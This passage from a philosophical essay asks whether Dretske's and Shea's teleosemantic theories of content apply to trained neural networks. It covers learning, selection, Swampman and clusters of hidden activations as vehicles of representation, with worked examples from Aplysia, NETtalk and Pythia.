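### Why the individual has to learn

In an ordinary thermostat, an engineer connects the metal strip to the furnace because the strip indicates the temperature. This connection depends on the engineer's beliefs and goals, which are what the theory is supposed to explain. Dretske needed a process that gives an indicator a function without relying on someone who already has beliefs.

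Natural selection meets that condition, but Dretske thought that it doesn't explain why an individual animal's circuits work as they do. Suppose that moths inherit a circuit that makes them dive when they hear a bat. Selection explains why most moths alive today have this circuit. But the circuit in a particular moth works as it does because of that moth's genes and development, and a moth raised far from any bats would have the same circuit. In the rat, by contrast, C's own correlation with the light during the rat's life helped cause the link to the lever.

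Dretske also used learning to address uncertainty about what an indicator represents. *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson, 1996) explains this through his example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer them towards magnetic north, which in northern oceans takes them down and away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. The magnetic state could therefore indicate either the direction of north or the location of the dangerous water. If a bacterium also had a light sensor that warned of the bright surface, neither cue would be necessary, which suggests that the state is about the water. A critic could still say that it indicates "magnetic north or bright light". Dretske answered that an animal capable of associative learning keeps adding new cues, so the list of cues changes over time, whereas we ordinarily take the meaning of a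 representation to stay the same.

This answer is weaker than the argument about structuring causes because it depends on the meaning staying fixed, which someone who identifies the meaning with the list of cues could deny. But it shows why, on Dretske's account, a creature that cannot learn has no beliefs.

Ludwig illustrates an awkward consequence of tying beliefs so closely to the past by imagining a person who has existed for exactly five minutes. We would readily explain what this person does by citing reasons, though the person has no learning history for those reasons to summarize.

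### Where desire comes in

Whether food is a reward for a rat depends on the rat's hunger, and Dretske built his account of desire on this dependence. As Ludwig summarizes it, a pure desire for an outcome R is a tendency for an internal indicator C to become linked to a movement M when making M while C is active results in R. The rat's desire for food thus enables food to recruit the light indicator as a cause of movement.

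Desire also affects behaviour after learning. A trained rat that sees the lever presses it only if it is hungry, so in this simple case a belief (C) and a desire (hunger) together produce the behaviour (M).

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed the idea into a complete theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On this view, a creature that could neither move nor feel could have desires if it could represent and learn in the right way. This is likely to seem outlandish, according to the entry, but it matters for neural networks because most of them have no body.

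Ludwig's main worry about the rat as a model is that a belief does not always produce the same behavior. Someone who believes that a colleague has insulted them may return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. Conditioning explains how C came to cause one kind of movement, but that history does not explain why C might later cause a different one. Dretske could say that learning recruits C for a more flexible role, in which its effect depends on the other states present. But Ludwig doubts that any coherent process could do this, since reinforcement responds only to stimuli at the body's surface, not to the distant things C is about.

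### Does conditioning work this way in neurons?

Lockery, a neuroscientist, and Stich, a philosopher, compared Dretske's sketch with what was known about nervous systems in 1989. They had little trouble finding candidates for C and M. Researchers had known for decades that cells in sensory areas of the brain respond to particular stimuli, and that stimulating certain regions of the brain and spinal cord can produce twitches, scratches and blinks.

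It was hard to explain how learning connects internal states (Cs) to movements (Ms), because neurobiologists knew very little about operant conditioning, in which a reward depends on what the animal does. They knew more about classical conditioning, as in Pavlov's dogs, where the reinforcer follows a stimulus regardless of the animal's behaviour. Lockery and Stich argued that Dretske's theory can treat both alike, because in each case the animal has many possible links between Cs and Ms, and learning selects the C that indicates the relevant stimulus. In classical conditioning that stimulus predicts the reinforcer, and in operant conditioning it predicts that a movement will bring the reinforcer.

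The best evidence came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than 20 sensory neurons respond to touch on different parts of the siphon and connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. A shock to the tail causes a much stronger withdrawal. After experimenters paired the activity of one sensory neuron with a tail shock, that neuron produced a larger gill response, while an unpaired neuron did not. Later work located the change at the connection between the sensory and motor neurons.

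This is close to what Dretske described. Each sensory neuron indicates touch at a particular place, and reinforcement strengthens the connection from the neuron whose stimulus predicted the shock. In the thermostat example, an electrician runs a new wire from the thermostat to the garage door, whereas learning in *Aplysia* strengthens existing connections. Lockery and Stich saw no problem in this. The theory requires only that what C indicates explains why its connection became stronger and another's did not.

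The match is good evidence that at least one nervous system contains a mechanism of the right form. It is weaker evidence about the rat, because it comes from a different kind of learning and from a reflex with only one response. Lockery and Stich expected other species to have the mechanism too, since evolution tends to conserve such mechanisms, but they thought a full account of operant conditioning was many decades away.

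### The bird and the butterflies

Lockery and Stich were much less convinced that the theory describes human belief. Beliefs can be specific. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother. Someone can also believe that a stone is a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes. But a single state indicates many things at once, and Lockery and Stich argued that Dretske's notion of function is not precise enough to determine which of them it represents.

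They used one of Dretske's own examples. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat. Viceroys look like monarchs but lack the substance. A bird eats several foul monarchs and learns to avoid anything that looks like them. It may also have eaten, without ill effects, a viceroy or two and an unusual monarch that had stored none of the substance. The state C that now makes the bird turn away could represent noxious monarchs, all monarchs, or monarchs and viceroys together.

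Under Dretske's rule, C represents a condition if C's indicating that condition explains its link to M. Only noxious monarchs punished the bird, so Lockery and Stich took the rule to favour noxious monarchs as what the bird's C represents. By the same reasoning, they argued, if a rat gets food for only some of its presses in the light, its C would represent only the flashes that went with food. But the rat presses at every flash, and nothing in it can distinguish a flash that will bring food from one that won't. On a sensible theory of learning, the rat has surely learned about the light.

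Suppose, then, that C represents everything the animal cannot tell apart. The bird's C would represent both monarchs and viceroys, and Lockery and Stich saw no way to exclude anything else that activates C. Whatever activated C would be part of what it represents, so C could never be wrong. The theory therefore either gives implausible contents or leaves no room for false belief.

Lockery and Stich still thought that Dretske had found something useful for animal psychology. To explain why one rat presses the lever in the light and its identical twin does not, we have to mention each animal's history and what its internal states indicated in the environment where it learned. A complete wiring diagram would not explain the difference. They left to future research whether the explanation also needs a notion of misrepresentation or belief. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*,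 gives a reason to doubt that it does: comparative psychologists rarely describe behaviour learned through simple conditioning in terms of representations, and tend to keep the word for more flexible behaviour.

### The best reply open to Dretske

The argument about the rat assumes that C can indicate something with which it is only loosely correlated. Suppose half of the presses in the light bring food. Given C, the probability that the light is on is 1, but the probability that this is a flash that will bring food is only 0.5. If indication requires a probability of 1 during learning, C indicates the light but not food-bringing flashes. C gained control of the lever because it indicates the light and the light makes food more likely.

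Under the same requirement, the bird's C represents "monarch or viceroy", provided that nothing else activated C while the bird was learning. The requirement also excludes anything that activates C only after learning, so if a scrap of orange paper activates C a year later, C misrepresents it. Lockery and Stich's conclusion that C can never be wrong follows only if later activations can change what C represents.

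In 1990, Dretske answered a harder version of the puzzle from Stich by requiring indicators to be perfectly reliable. As Richardson recounts it, a region has 100,000 butterflies at every longitude, all monarchs at the eastern end and all viceroys at the western end, with the proportions changing steadily in between. At what point does a bird flying west cease to have a monarch indicator? Any cut-off short of perfect reliability looks arbitrary. Richardson objects that a strong wind could always blow a viceroy east. If Dretske meant only that errors must be rare enough to ignore, someone still has to say how rare that is.

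Buckner adds that real learning seldom meets the strict condition. Animals make mistakes throughout training, and skilled people keep improving for decades, so there may be no error-free period in which to determine the content. But if indication does not require perfect correlation, the bird's C again indicates many overlapping things. The reply therefore works best in a laboratory box, where the experimenter controls what can activate C. Even there, it yields only coarse content, so it cannot explain how Oedipus's two beliefs about the same woman differed.

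### From the rat to the network

Much of the theory carries over to a photograph sorter:

| In Dretske's theory | The rat | The network |
|---|---|---|
| F | The light is on | The picture contains a dog |
| C | A brain state that responds to the light | A hidden activation |
| M | Pressing the lever | A higher score for "dog" |
| Triggering cause | The light comes on | Someone enters a photograph of a dog |
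| Structuring cause | Food for earlier presses in the light | Weight updates from earlier labelled photographs |
| What drives learning | Food, given hunger | The error, computed from the label |

Recruitment is easiest to see in a network whose indicators cannot change. Take the earlier example with two independent inputs and x₁ as the target, but give the network two hidden units with frozen incoming weights. One unit's activation equals x₁, the other's equals x₂, and both outgoing weights start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first averaged update is

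Δv₁ = 0.5 × E[x₁ · x₁] = 0.5
Δv₂ = 0.5 × E[x₁ · x₂] = 0

Only the first unit gains control over the output. If the target had been x₂, only the second would have. So what each unit indicates explains why training strengthens one connection and not the other, as with the sensory neurons in *Aplysia*.

Networks offer an answer to part of Ludwig's objection about flexible behaviour. A hidden unit usually feeds many others, and its effect on the output depends on what else is active. Backpropagation adds up the error signals from these connections, across examples with different surrounding activations. It can therefore fit a unit for a role that varies with context, which Ludwig doubted reinforcement could do. The rest of his objection still applies, because the updates depend directly on pixels and labels, not on dogs.

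The fit is worse when the hidden units can also learn. The rat's C indicates the light before it controls the lever, so the fact that it indicates the light can explain why it came to control the lever. In a network, the same update changes both what a unit indicates and what it controls. Training mostly built new detectors in Pythia's middle layers, so there were no finished indicators there for it to put to use. The hidden states that encoded a subject's number before the readout used it come closer to Dretske's order.

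One could apply the theory to each training update separately. At each step, an activation's existing correlation with dogs helps explain why its outgoing weight grows. This preserves part of Dretske's explanation, in which the unit gains control because it indicates dogs, but here having some control also makes the unit a better indicator of dogs. A half-trained detector gives many false alarms, so the step-by-step version needs the looser notion of indication and loses the best reply to Lockery and Stich.

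The feedback also differs, because a label meets no need of the network and arrives whatever the network outputs, though the output affects the size of the correction. In this respect, learning from labels resembles classical conditioning more than the rat's operant learning. If Lockery and Stich are right that the theory covers both kinds of learning, the absence of trial and error is not a serious obstacle to recruitment.

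The absence of anything like hunger is a harder problem. For Dretske, a desire is a tendency of the animal itself, whereas a training program outside the network usually computes the loss and changes the weights. On Schroeder's theory, a network without a body could have desires, but only if it used its own representations of an outcome to drive its learning, which an ordinary photograph sorter does not do. Training with rewards looks more like the rat's situation, because the feedback depends on which output the network tries. But the designers normally choose what earns the reward, much as an engineer chooses what a thermostat should control. This leaves open whether the resulting functions belong to the network or only to its designers' purposes.

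Next-word prediction has no reward, and Buckner's alternative to Dretske suits it better in some ways. For Buckner, a state represents whatever it reliably tends to carry better information about as the system learns from prediction errors, rather than what it indicated when it was recruited. This can apply to an indicator that is still forming, since its content depends on where the corrections are leading and not on its initial accuracy. But Buckner grounds content in an agent's own ability to detect its errors, and developed the theory for whole animals that explore their surroundings. In ordinary language-model training, the training program compares each prediction with the text, and that comparison stops when training ends.

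## Can training give a network's internal states functions?

Dretske's theory applies to a hidden activation only if indicating something is its function. A fuel gauge has its function because an engineer decided what it was for, but no one decides what the hidden units of a photograph sorter are for, so any functions they have must come from training. There is a similar puzzle in biology about how organs have functions although no one designed them. Teleosemantic theories usually explain these functions by a history of selection.

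### Functions from selection

According to the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, uses the example of zebra stripes. Stripes seem to deter biting flies, and if striped zebras left more offspring for that reason, then deterring flies is a function of the stripes. Entertaining tourists is not, because it had nothing to do with why zebras have stripes. The theory also explains malfunction, because a trait can have been selected for something that its present condition prevents it from doing.

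Garson thinks the usual version of the theory is too narrow, because it gives functions only to things that reproduce. Synapses, the connections between neurons, don't reproduce, but they compete. If experimenters cover one of a newborn kitten's eyes for a few months, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye, and they stay that way after the patch comes off. If the kitten loses the use of both eyes, its neurons remain as responsive to both as before. So when only one eye is covered, its synapses are lost because those from the open eye drive them out, not simply because they go unused.

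On Garson's broader theory, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a population. The population requirement excludes cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but biologists don't say that hardness has a function in rocks. Garson argues that these rocks do not form a population, because how long one lasts does not affect the others.

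### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Gradient descent keeps and strengthens what reduces the error. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that this is selection, with the network's parameters as the things selected. One objection is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which compares training to artificial selection, calls this the crucial disanalogy. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* replies that breeders also control the variation in their animals' offspring, yet breeding is still cumulative selection.

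That reply seems right, but a more serious difference remains. A breeder chooses among many animals, whereas ordinary gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights. The gradient estimates how slightly different weights would perform, but no network with those weights needs to exist, so the current network was not selected over existing alternatives.

*What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) suggests looking for rivals inside the network, where the candidates are the features that the hidden units compute. On this proposal, each gradient step evaluates these features and strengthens the paths from the useful ones.

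A small example shows that hidden units can compete in Garson's sense. As before, x₁ and x₂ are independent, the target is x₁ and the learning rate is 0.5. The network has two hidden units with frozen incoming weights. The first is a perfect indicator, h₁ = x₁. The second, h₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, has a correlation of 0.6 with the target. Their outgoing weights start at 0 and change by

Δv₁ = 0.5 × (1 − v₁ − 0.6v₂)
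Δv₂ = 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.6v₁ − v₂)

| Step | v₁ | v₂ | v₂ if the first unit is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

On its own, the second unit would keep an outgoing weight of 0.6. Alongside the first unit, which is a better indicator, it gains some control at first and then loses it, because the first unit leaves less and less error for it to reduce. Much the same happens with the kitten's two eyes. The first unit's connection outlasts the second's because of what the first unit indicates, and what happens to each connection depends on the other.

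In gradient descent, competition comes from the shared error. Under Hebb's rule, a simpler learning rule, a connection strengthens when the neurons at its two ends are active together. Garson holds that this rule alone creates no new functions, because it selects nothing. Gradient descent also multiplies two quantities to update each weight, but one of them is an error that depends on what every other unit already contributes.

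Two problems weaken this result. First, the single hidden unit in the earlier example learned by the same rule but had no other unit to compete with, so on Garson's definition it seems to have gained no function. It would be strange if adding a second, useless unit could change that. Second, the definition is unsettled. In response to the point about populations, critics described rocks that do affect one another, colliding as they roll down a mountain or grinding together in a tumbler. Garson later accepted that the rockfall case requires a substantive revision of the theory. Mutual influence among hidden units therefore can't be enough to give them functions.

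Training with rewards comes closer to the trial-and-error learning that Garson accepts as a source of functions. The network produces different outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. Because the probabilities of "dog", "fox" and "car" must add up to 1, one can rise only if another falls. But this process selects among outputs. The reward reaches the hidden units through the same backward pass as any other error signal, so the case for selection among those units is no stronger than it is for training without rewards.

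Developers may also train several networks and keep the best, which is a straightforward case of selection among variants. This selection explains why they kept that network, but not why a particular unit inside it came to control the score for "dog".

### Shea's alternative: stabilised functions

Shea avoids the question of whether learning is really selection. His theory is called varitel semantics because both the source of a system's functions and the relation between its internal states and the world can vary. That relation, which helps the system perform its functions, may be a correlation or a structural match like the one between a map and a town.

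For Shea, the functions that matter for content belong to the outputs of a whole system. An output is a task function if it meets two conditions:

- **Robustness.** The system produces the output in response to a range of different inputs, and in a range of relevant circumstances.
- **History or design.** Natural selection, learning with feedback, or a contribution to an organism's survival has stabilised the output. Alternatively, someone designed the system to produce it.

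Shea lists the stabilising processes because a general formula counts too many things as functions. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that F is a function of S if S does F and is there because it does F. But a leaking gas hose may stay in place because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, and poisoning people is not the hose's function. A list is less elegant than Garson's definition, and it raises the question of what its members have in common. Shea answers that in nature these processes tend to occur together with robust behaviour and with internal states that track the world, and that this combination is why explanations in terms of representation work.

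Shea illustrates the theory with a simple machine that moves along a line. One internal register tracks its position and another holds a target. The difference between them sets the speed of its wheels, so the machine stops when it reaches the target. The target changes at random until the machine happens to stop at a power source and recharge, which fixes the target there. Reaching the power source is now a task function. If noise in the position register later makes the machine stop too early, the register's misrepresentation of the position explains the failure.

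An internal state represents a condition when its correlation with that condition directly explains how the system performs its task. Shea calls such a correlation unmediated explanatory information. Shea's example of a trained network is ALCOVE, a 1992 model that classifies objects by features such as size and brightness. Shea supposes it has learned to put objects of category A in one box and objects of category B in another. Feedback replaced arrangements of weights that tended to give wrong answers and stabilised those that gave right ones, so putting each object in the correct box became a task function. A hidden unit that responds to one particular object represents that object, because identifying the object is a step between detecting its features and choosing a box.

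On Shea's theory, training gives functions to what the network does, and internal states get their content from helping to explain how the network does it. Unlike Dretske's theory, this doesn't require an indicator to exist before learning can recruit it. Shea notes that the correlations can develop while the system is learning how to behave, and that this happens when someone trains an artificial network. That removes one of the main obstacles to applying Dretske's idea to networks, and it makes a lone hidden unit no harder to deal with than a competing pair.

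It is less obvious that labels count as feedback in the required sense. An output has a stabilised function when the system produces it partly because of what similar outputs led to before. But a label can raise the score for "dog" even if the network has never given that answer. Shea's definition allows for this because it includes cases in which near misses or failures shape the behaviour, as when a rat that hates swimming learns to find a submerged platform. A network's wrong answers likewise shape the next correction, so I would count labelled training as learning with feedback, though reward training is the clearer case.

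The robustness condition excludes some systems. On Shea's account, a plant that closes its flowers at night in response to temperature alone has no task function, while one that also responds to light does. A photograph sorter labels very different pictures "dog", so it easily meets the condition for inputs. It is less clear what its outputs achieve, and Shea had to imagine boxes to give ALCOVE a definite task. A language model trained only on text has no obvious task beyond text, though fine-tuning, a later round of training, might give it functions directed at the world.

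### How information becomes representation

If training creates representations, it must start from something that does not yet represent. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, uses this point against an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that people cannot learn new basic concepts. Fodor's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to test a hypothesis, such as "these things are carburettors".
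2. No one can test a hypothesis without already being able to represent it.
3. Learning can therefore only combine concepts that the learner already has.
4. Most everyday concepts are not combinations of simpler ones, so they must be innate.

Few people find it plausible that the concept of a carburettor is innate, and Fodor later softened the conclusion. Other critics had described ways of learning that do not involve testing hypotheses, but these still began with existing representations. Shea went further and rejected the assumption that a psychological explanation of a new representation must mention the content of earlier ones.

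The main example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn English text into a code for its pronunciation. Before training, its hidden activations carried information about the letters, as any activations would, but they were not organised in any relevant way. After training, they fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, and later processing used this division to produce the pronunciation code. The weight updates that produced this division depended on correlations and errors, so the network did not need to represent vowels beforehand in order to learn to represent them.

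Fodor had also argued that neural networks offer nothing new. If a representation is spread over many units, either the units are just its physical parts, or they are themselves representations and the new one is a combination of old ones. Shea's reply is that units can carry information without representing anything. In one network for classifying colours, the input was a list of 12 light readings, each written as eight binary digits, so a single one of the 96 input units held one digit of a number and meant nothing alone. Such units can still explain how a representation develops, because training makes use of the information they carry. (Shea holds that the resulting representations are often clusters of activations.)

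This also distinguishes learning from an accidental blow to the head, which might rewire someone's brain to produce the same concept. Training extracts information from the examples, and the resulting state responds to vowels because the examples contained vowels.

The reply to Fodor works, but a full account of the training still relies on representational content. NETtalk's modellers took its output units to stand for speech sounds and computed the errors on that basis. Training did not require the network to have the concept of a vowel, but the error signal depended on people who already understood pronunciation.

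*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can fix a state's content only if something downstream already uses the state in an organised way, so teleosemantics presupposes part of what an account of the origin of representation should explain. This problem matters less for hidden units than in most cases, because training builds the downstream use as well. In the earlier example with v = 0, the hidden unit had no effect on the output until the first update gave it one. But the designers supply the wiring, the output units and the standard of success before training begins.

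### Does the function belong to the network or to its engineers?

Dretske distinguished natural functions from those that people assign. In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), he argued that a computer's symbols mean something to the people who use them, but that this meaning does not affect what the machine does. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (1994), he argued that the ingredients in any recipe for a mind cannot include anyone's purposes, the same condition that the engineer's thermostat failed to meet.

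By that standard, engineers clearly assign the meaning of a photograph sorter's outputs. If they swapped the names "dog" and "car" in the label file, the same activations would count as different answers, even though the network hadn't changed. The engineers also chose the loss and the photographs, so every function in the network seems to be an extension of their purposes.

An experimenter chose what would earn food in the rat's box, but Dretske still regarded the resulting function as the rat's own, because what the rat's internal state indicated explained why that state came to control the lever pressing. The same reasoning applies to a hidden unit that gains control of a network's output because it indicates dogs. No engineer picked that unit or decided what it should respond to. Garson similarly argues that when minds do the selecting, as in mate choice, the function depends on what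 was selected and not on what anyone thinks now.

The two sources of function, training feedback and the engineers' intentions, can also conflict. Suppose engineers want to detect trucks and don't notice that every truck in their training set has a red star in the corner. A hidden unit that responds to the star will gain control of the output. Because the unit's role comes from the feedback, the engineers' intentions do not make it a truck detector.

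The engineers' purposes explain why the network has a standard of success, and the training history explains which internal states came to serve it. I think only the output labels are assigned in the sense that troubled Dretske. The hidden units' functions are natural in origin but serve an external standard, rather like a sheepdog's herding instinct, which breeders favoured for their own reasons. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks the standard must come from the system's own needs, such as the rat's hunger. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a blog post, doubts that this demand makes sense. Gradient descent optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people, so a search for purposes that owe nothing to an earlier process may only lead further back.

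### Leftovers, copies and later training

Some hidden units respond to recognisable things only because of their random initial weights. On a historical theory of function, such a unit has no function until training gives it a role. If its outgoing weight then grows because of what the unit indicates, it gains a function, even if its incoming weights never change. The few detectors that survived from the start of Pythia's training could have acquired functions in this way. A unit has no function if it survived only because nothing pushed its weights in either direction.

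By-products of training are harder to recognise, because they can be as orderly as the states that training favoured. At one stage of training, the larger Pythia model encoded whether a subject was singular or plural but did not yet use that information to choose a verb. The information then had no function in choosing verbs, though it may have had one in some other prediction.

Copying a trained network raises a different problem because the copy has had no training of its own. Selected-effects theories easily accommodate this case, since most biological functions arise when traits are inherited by copying. A newborn zebra's stripes, for example, have a function before they have deterred any flies. The case is harder for Dretske's account because he denied that selection explains why an individual moth's circuits work as they do. But a copied network differs from the moth, because each of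 its weights has its value because of what the original's units indicated during training. The original's learning therefore explains how this particular copy is wired.

Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. It does not copy internal states, so the small network's hidden units must get their functions from their own training. Their standard of success is also different, because the small network gets a lower loss for repeating the larger one's mistakes, such as labeling some foxes "dog".

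On a historical theory of function, a network keeps its functions when developers freeze its weights, as they usually do before people use it. A frozen dog detector still has the function of detecting dogs if someone points its camera at a city with no dogs, just as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. But a frozen network can't acquire new functions by learning.

Many networks are trained in stages with different objectives. A language model may first learn to predict text and then to produce answers that people prefer. A state that served the first objective can end up serving the second, or both, and the two may conflict. Garson accepts such conflicts in biology. The brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex, and then acquired through learning the function of pursuing cocaine at their expense. Some critics consider this a defect in the theory, but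 Garson considers it a useful consequence. He points out that the traditional theory also allows conflicts, because selection can favour a trait in individuals and oppose it in groups.

Shea likewise allows different histories to give one system conflicting task functions, and expects explanations in terms of content to be less useful when this happens. This seems right for a network trained in several stages. If the last stage strengthened a state for a new reason, that reason is part of the state's function. The older function is the only candidate if the last stage left the state alone. However, unlike biological traits, which tend to decay when selection stops maintaining them, an unused weight can keep its value indefinitely. A network may therefore contain many states whose functions date from a training stage that no longer matters to what the network does.

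### Swampman and the accidental network

All of these verdicts depend on history, but a thought experiment seems to show that history can't matter so much. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks, talks and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. But he has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so if content depends on such a history, his thoughts are about nothing. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls this by far the scariest threat to such theories.

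A faulty program could, by chance, fill a file with random bits that match the weights of a trained photograph sorter. This is possible, though for a million weights of 16 bits each, the probability is one in 2 to the power of 16 million. The accidental network would produce the same outputs as the trained one, and any intervention on its hidden units would have the same effects. On a historical theory, only the trained network represents dogs, but examining the two files could not show which network was trained.

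Defenders of the view that functions depend on history have answered the Swampman objection in several ways. Dretske described a car, identical to his own Toyota, that a whirlwind assembles by chance. Its fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but nothing gives the gauge the function of indicating fuel, so it doesn't represent the fuel level. Dretske hoped that readers who agreed about the gauge would come to agree about Swampman. David Papineau compares the theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. On his view, an imaginary creature that merely behaves like a thinker is no more an objection to a theory of actual thought than an imaginary liquid that merely behaves like water is to the chemistry.

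*Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a conference paper, offers a substitute for content in Swampman's case. A hiker might find a rock shaped like Davidson's house and use it to work out the layout of the rooms, even though the rock doesn't represent the house. Similarly, Swampman's brain happens to match the world well enough that we can explain his success by treating his states as if they had content. The substitute fails in cases of error. If Davidson takes an elm for a beech, the history of the state he applies to it shows that he is mistaken. If one of Swampman's states fits elms and beeches equally badly, nothing determines which of them it is wrong about.

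Shea bases the best of the historical replies on this point. Two creatures might arise by chance, one of which (Catcher) reliably catches moving objects, while the other (Misser) reliably reaches a little to one side, so that they glance off its hand. A random change might then turn Catcher into Misser. Shea argues that, without a history, there is no answer to whether it has begun to fail or begun to succeed at something else, and so no success or failure for correct and incorrect representation to explain. The accidental network raises the same question. If a second random file produced a network that reliably labelled dogs as cars, neither network would be making a mistake.

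Shea softens the conclusion in two ways. He limits the argument to simple systems, so a swamp human might have conscious thoughts with content from the start. He also says that a creature that learns would soon acquire task functions by interacting with its surroundings. Landau and Keren apply this idea to machine learning, where functions can come from learning, design and stabilisation without any evolutionary past. But an accidental network with frozen weights would not acquire functions this way, however long it ran. It would get a function only if someone resumed its training or adopted it for a purpose, and in the second case the function would be assigned.

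Other philosophers define functions without appeal to history. Timothy Schroeder holds that a state has the function of matching some condition if the system now regulates it towards doing so, which requires a mechanism that changes the state when it fails to match. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Neither theory does much to give functions to the states of a network whose weights arose by chance. A frozen network has no mechanism that corrects its hidden states when they are wrong, and it has no offspring. Defining a unit's function as whatever would lower the loss doesn't help much either, because a file of random bits comes with no loss function, and for any behaviour one can invent a loss function that the behaviour minimises.

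*Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers a looser alternative, on which a thing has meaning if the hypothesis that something optimised it predicts its structure well. Swampman and the accidental network meet this condition. Any cloud of gas whose atoms happen for an instant to spell "1+1=2" also seems to meet it, and the post accepts this consequence.

Hundertmark argues that every ahistorical theory of function faces a dilemma, because each depends on what a system would do under certain conditions. If those are the system's actual conditions, its states lose their content too easily. On Schroeder's theory, for example, a blindfolded person's visual states would stop representing anything until the blindfold came off, because the person has no working mechanism for correcting them. If the conditions are instead normal ones, something has to determine what is normal, and the most plausible candidates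 are design and past selection. The same choice arises for a photograph sorter that receives pictures from a broken camera. The claim that its dog detector would work properly with normal pictures requires a standard for which pictures are normal, and the obvious standard is similarity to the pictures in its training set.

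## Which parts of a network carry content?

Dretske did not need to specify which state of the rat's brain was C. His theory required only that some state responded to the light and came to control the lever. Anyone who applies the theory to a trained network has to be more specific, because a layer's activations contain many candidates for C that indicate different things.

Suppose that a layer has two hidden units and receives 100 photographs each of dogs, foxes and cars:

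| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Fox | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |

A high activation in unit 1 indicates "dog or fox", and a high activation in unit 2 indicates "dog or car". Neither unit alone raises the probability of a dog above 0.5. But if we plot each pair of activations as a point on a graph, the points form three clusters, and a point in the cluster at (1, 1) indicates a dog with certainty. A direction, or weighted combination of units, gives another indicator. For example, unit 1 minus unit 2 is 1 for foxes, 0 for dogs and −1 for cars.

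So whether this layer contains a reliable dog indicator depends on how one divides up its activity, and so does what counts as an error. If high activation in unit 1 represents dogs, it misrepresents all 100 foxes as dogs, but if the cluster at (1, 1) represents dogs, there are no errors. Measuring the correlations more carefully won't show which division is right, because each division has its own correlations, so a theory of content needs some other reason for choosing its vehicles.

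### Shea's argument for clusters

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, chose the vehicles of content by what they have to explain. Two networks that learn the same task from different random weights usually end up with very different weights. Yet both give the right answers, often on inputs that were not in the training data of either network. A good choice of vehicles should explain what the two networks have in common and why they succeed on new inputs.

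Single hidden units are poor candidates for carrying content. Modellers assign a property to each output unit, and many treated hidden units the same way. They looked for what a unit's activating inputs had in common and took the unit to represent that "microfeature". A pattern across the whole layer then represented a mixture of microfeatures. Shea objected that these microfeatures tend to be long lists of alternatives, unlike anything in ordinary descriptions of thought. Adding a unit would also change the content of every pattern in the layer. And because units rarely match from one network to the next, microfeatures cannot explain a success that the networks share.

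Shea proposed clusters instead, in a theory that he published in 2007. In a layer with n units, each pattern of activation is a point in an n-dimensional space, the layer's state space. To find the clusters, one goes through these steps:

1. Train the network until it classifies most of the training examples correctly.
2. Freeze the weights, present the examples again and record the hidden activations.
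3. Keep the points for the examples that the network gets right.
4. Group the points that lie close to one another and far from the rest.

The bolder version of the proposal treats every pattern within a cluster as the same vehicle. Shea compares this with a digital computer where, for example, any voltage from 0 to 1.4 counts as a 0 and anything higher as a 1. Closeness matters because nearby patterns produce similar sums in the next layer.

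This describes how the network works, but it does not yet show that clusters represent anything. For that, Shea relies on correct answers to new inputs and sets four conditions:

1. The network correctly classifies some inputs that differ from all its training examples.
2. The new inputs fall into the same hidden clusters as training examples.
3. They do so because they share some property with the training examples there.
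4. That property is relevant to the task.

When all four conditions hold, the property shared by a cluster's examples explains why a procedure that worked in training works again. The cluster then represents that property, provided that the property distinguishes these examples from those in other clusters and bears causally or constitutively on the right output. If a new input lands in the cluster but lacks the property, the cluster misrepresents that input.

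The rule needs a prior limit on what counts as a property. Shea imagines one cluster of red samples and another of blue ones. Every red sample is also "red or blue or green or yellow", every blue one is also "red or blue or green or purple", and these two descriptions differ. Shea excludes them by admitting only properties that could figure in natural laws, and leaves the question of which properties those are to metaphysics. This is reasonable, but it means that choosing clusters as vehicles does not by itself solve the disjunction problem.

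### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

NETtalk, the pronunciation network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the 1980s, is Shea's simplest example. It received seven letters at a time and predicted the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units for the letters, 80 hidden units, and 26 output units for features of the sound and its stress. After training on about 1,000 words of a child's speech, it was right about 95% of the time on those words and 78% on further text from the same child.

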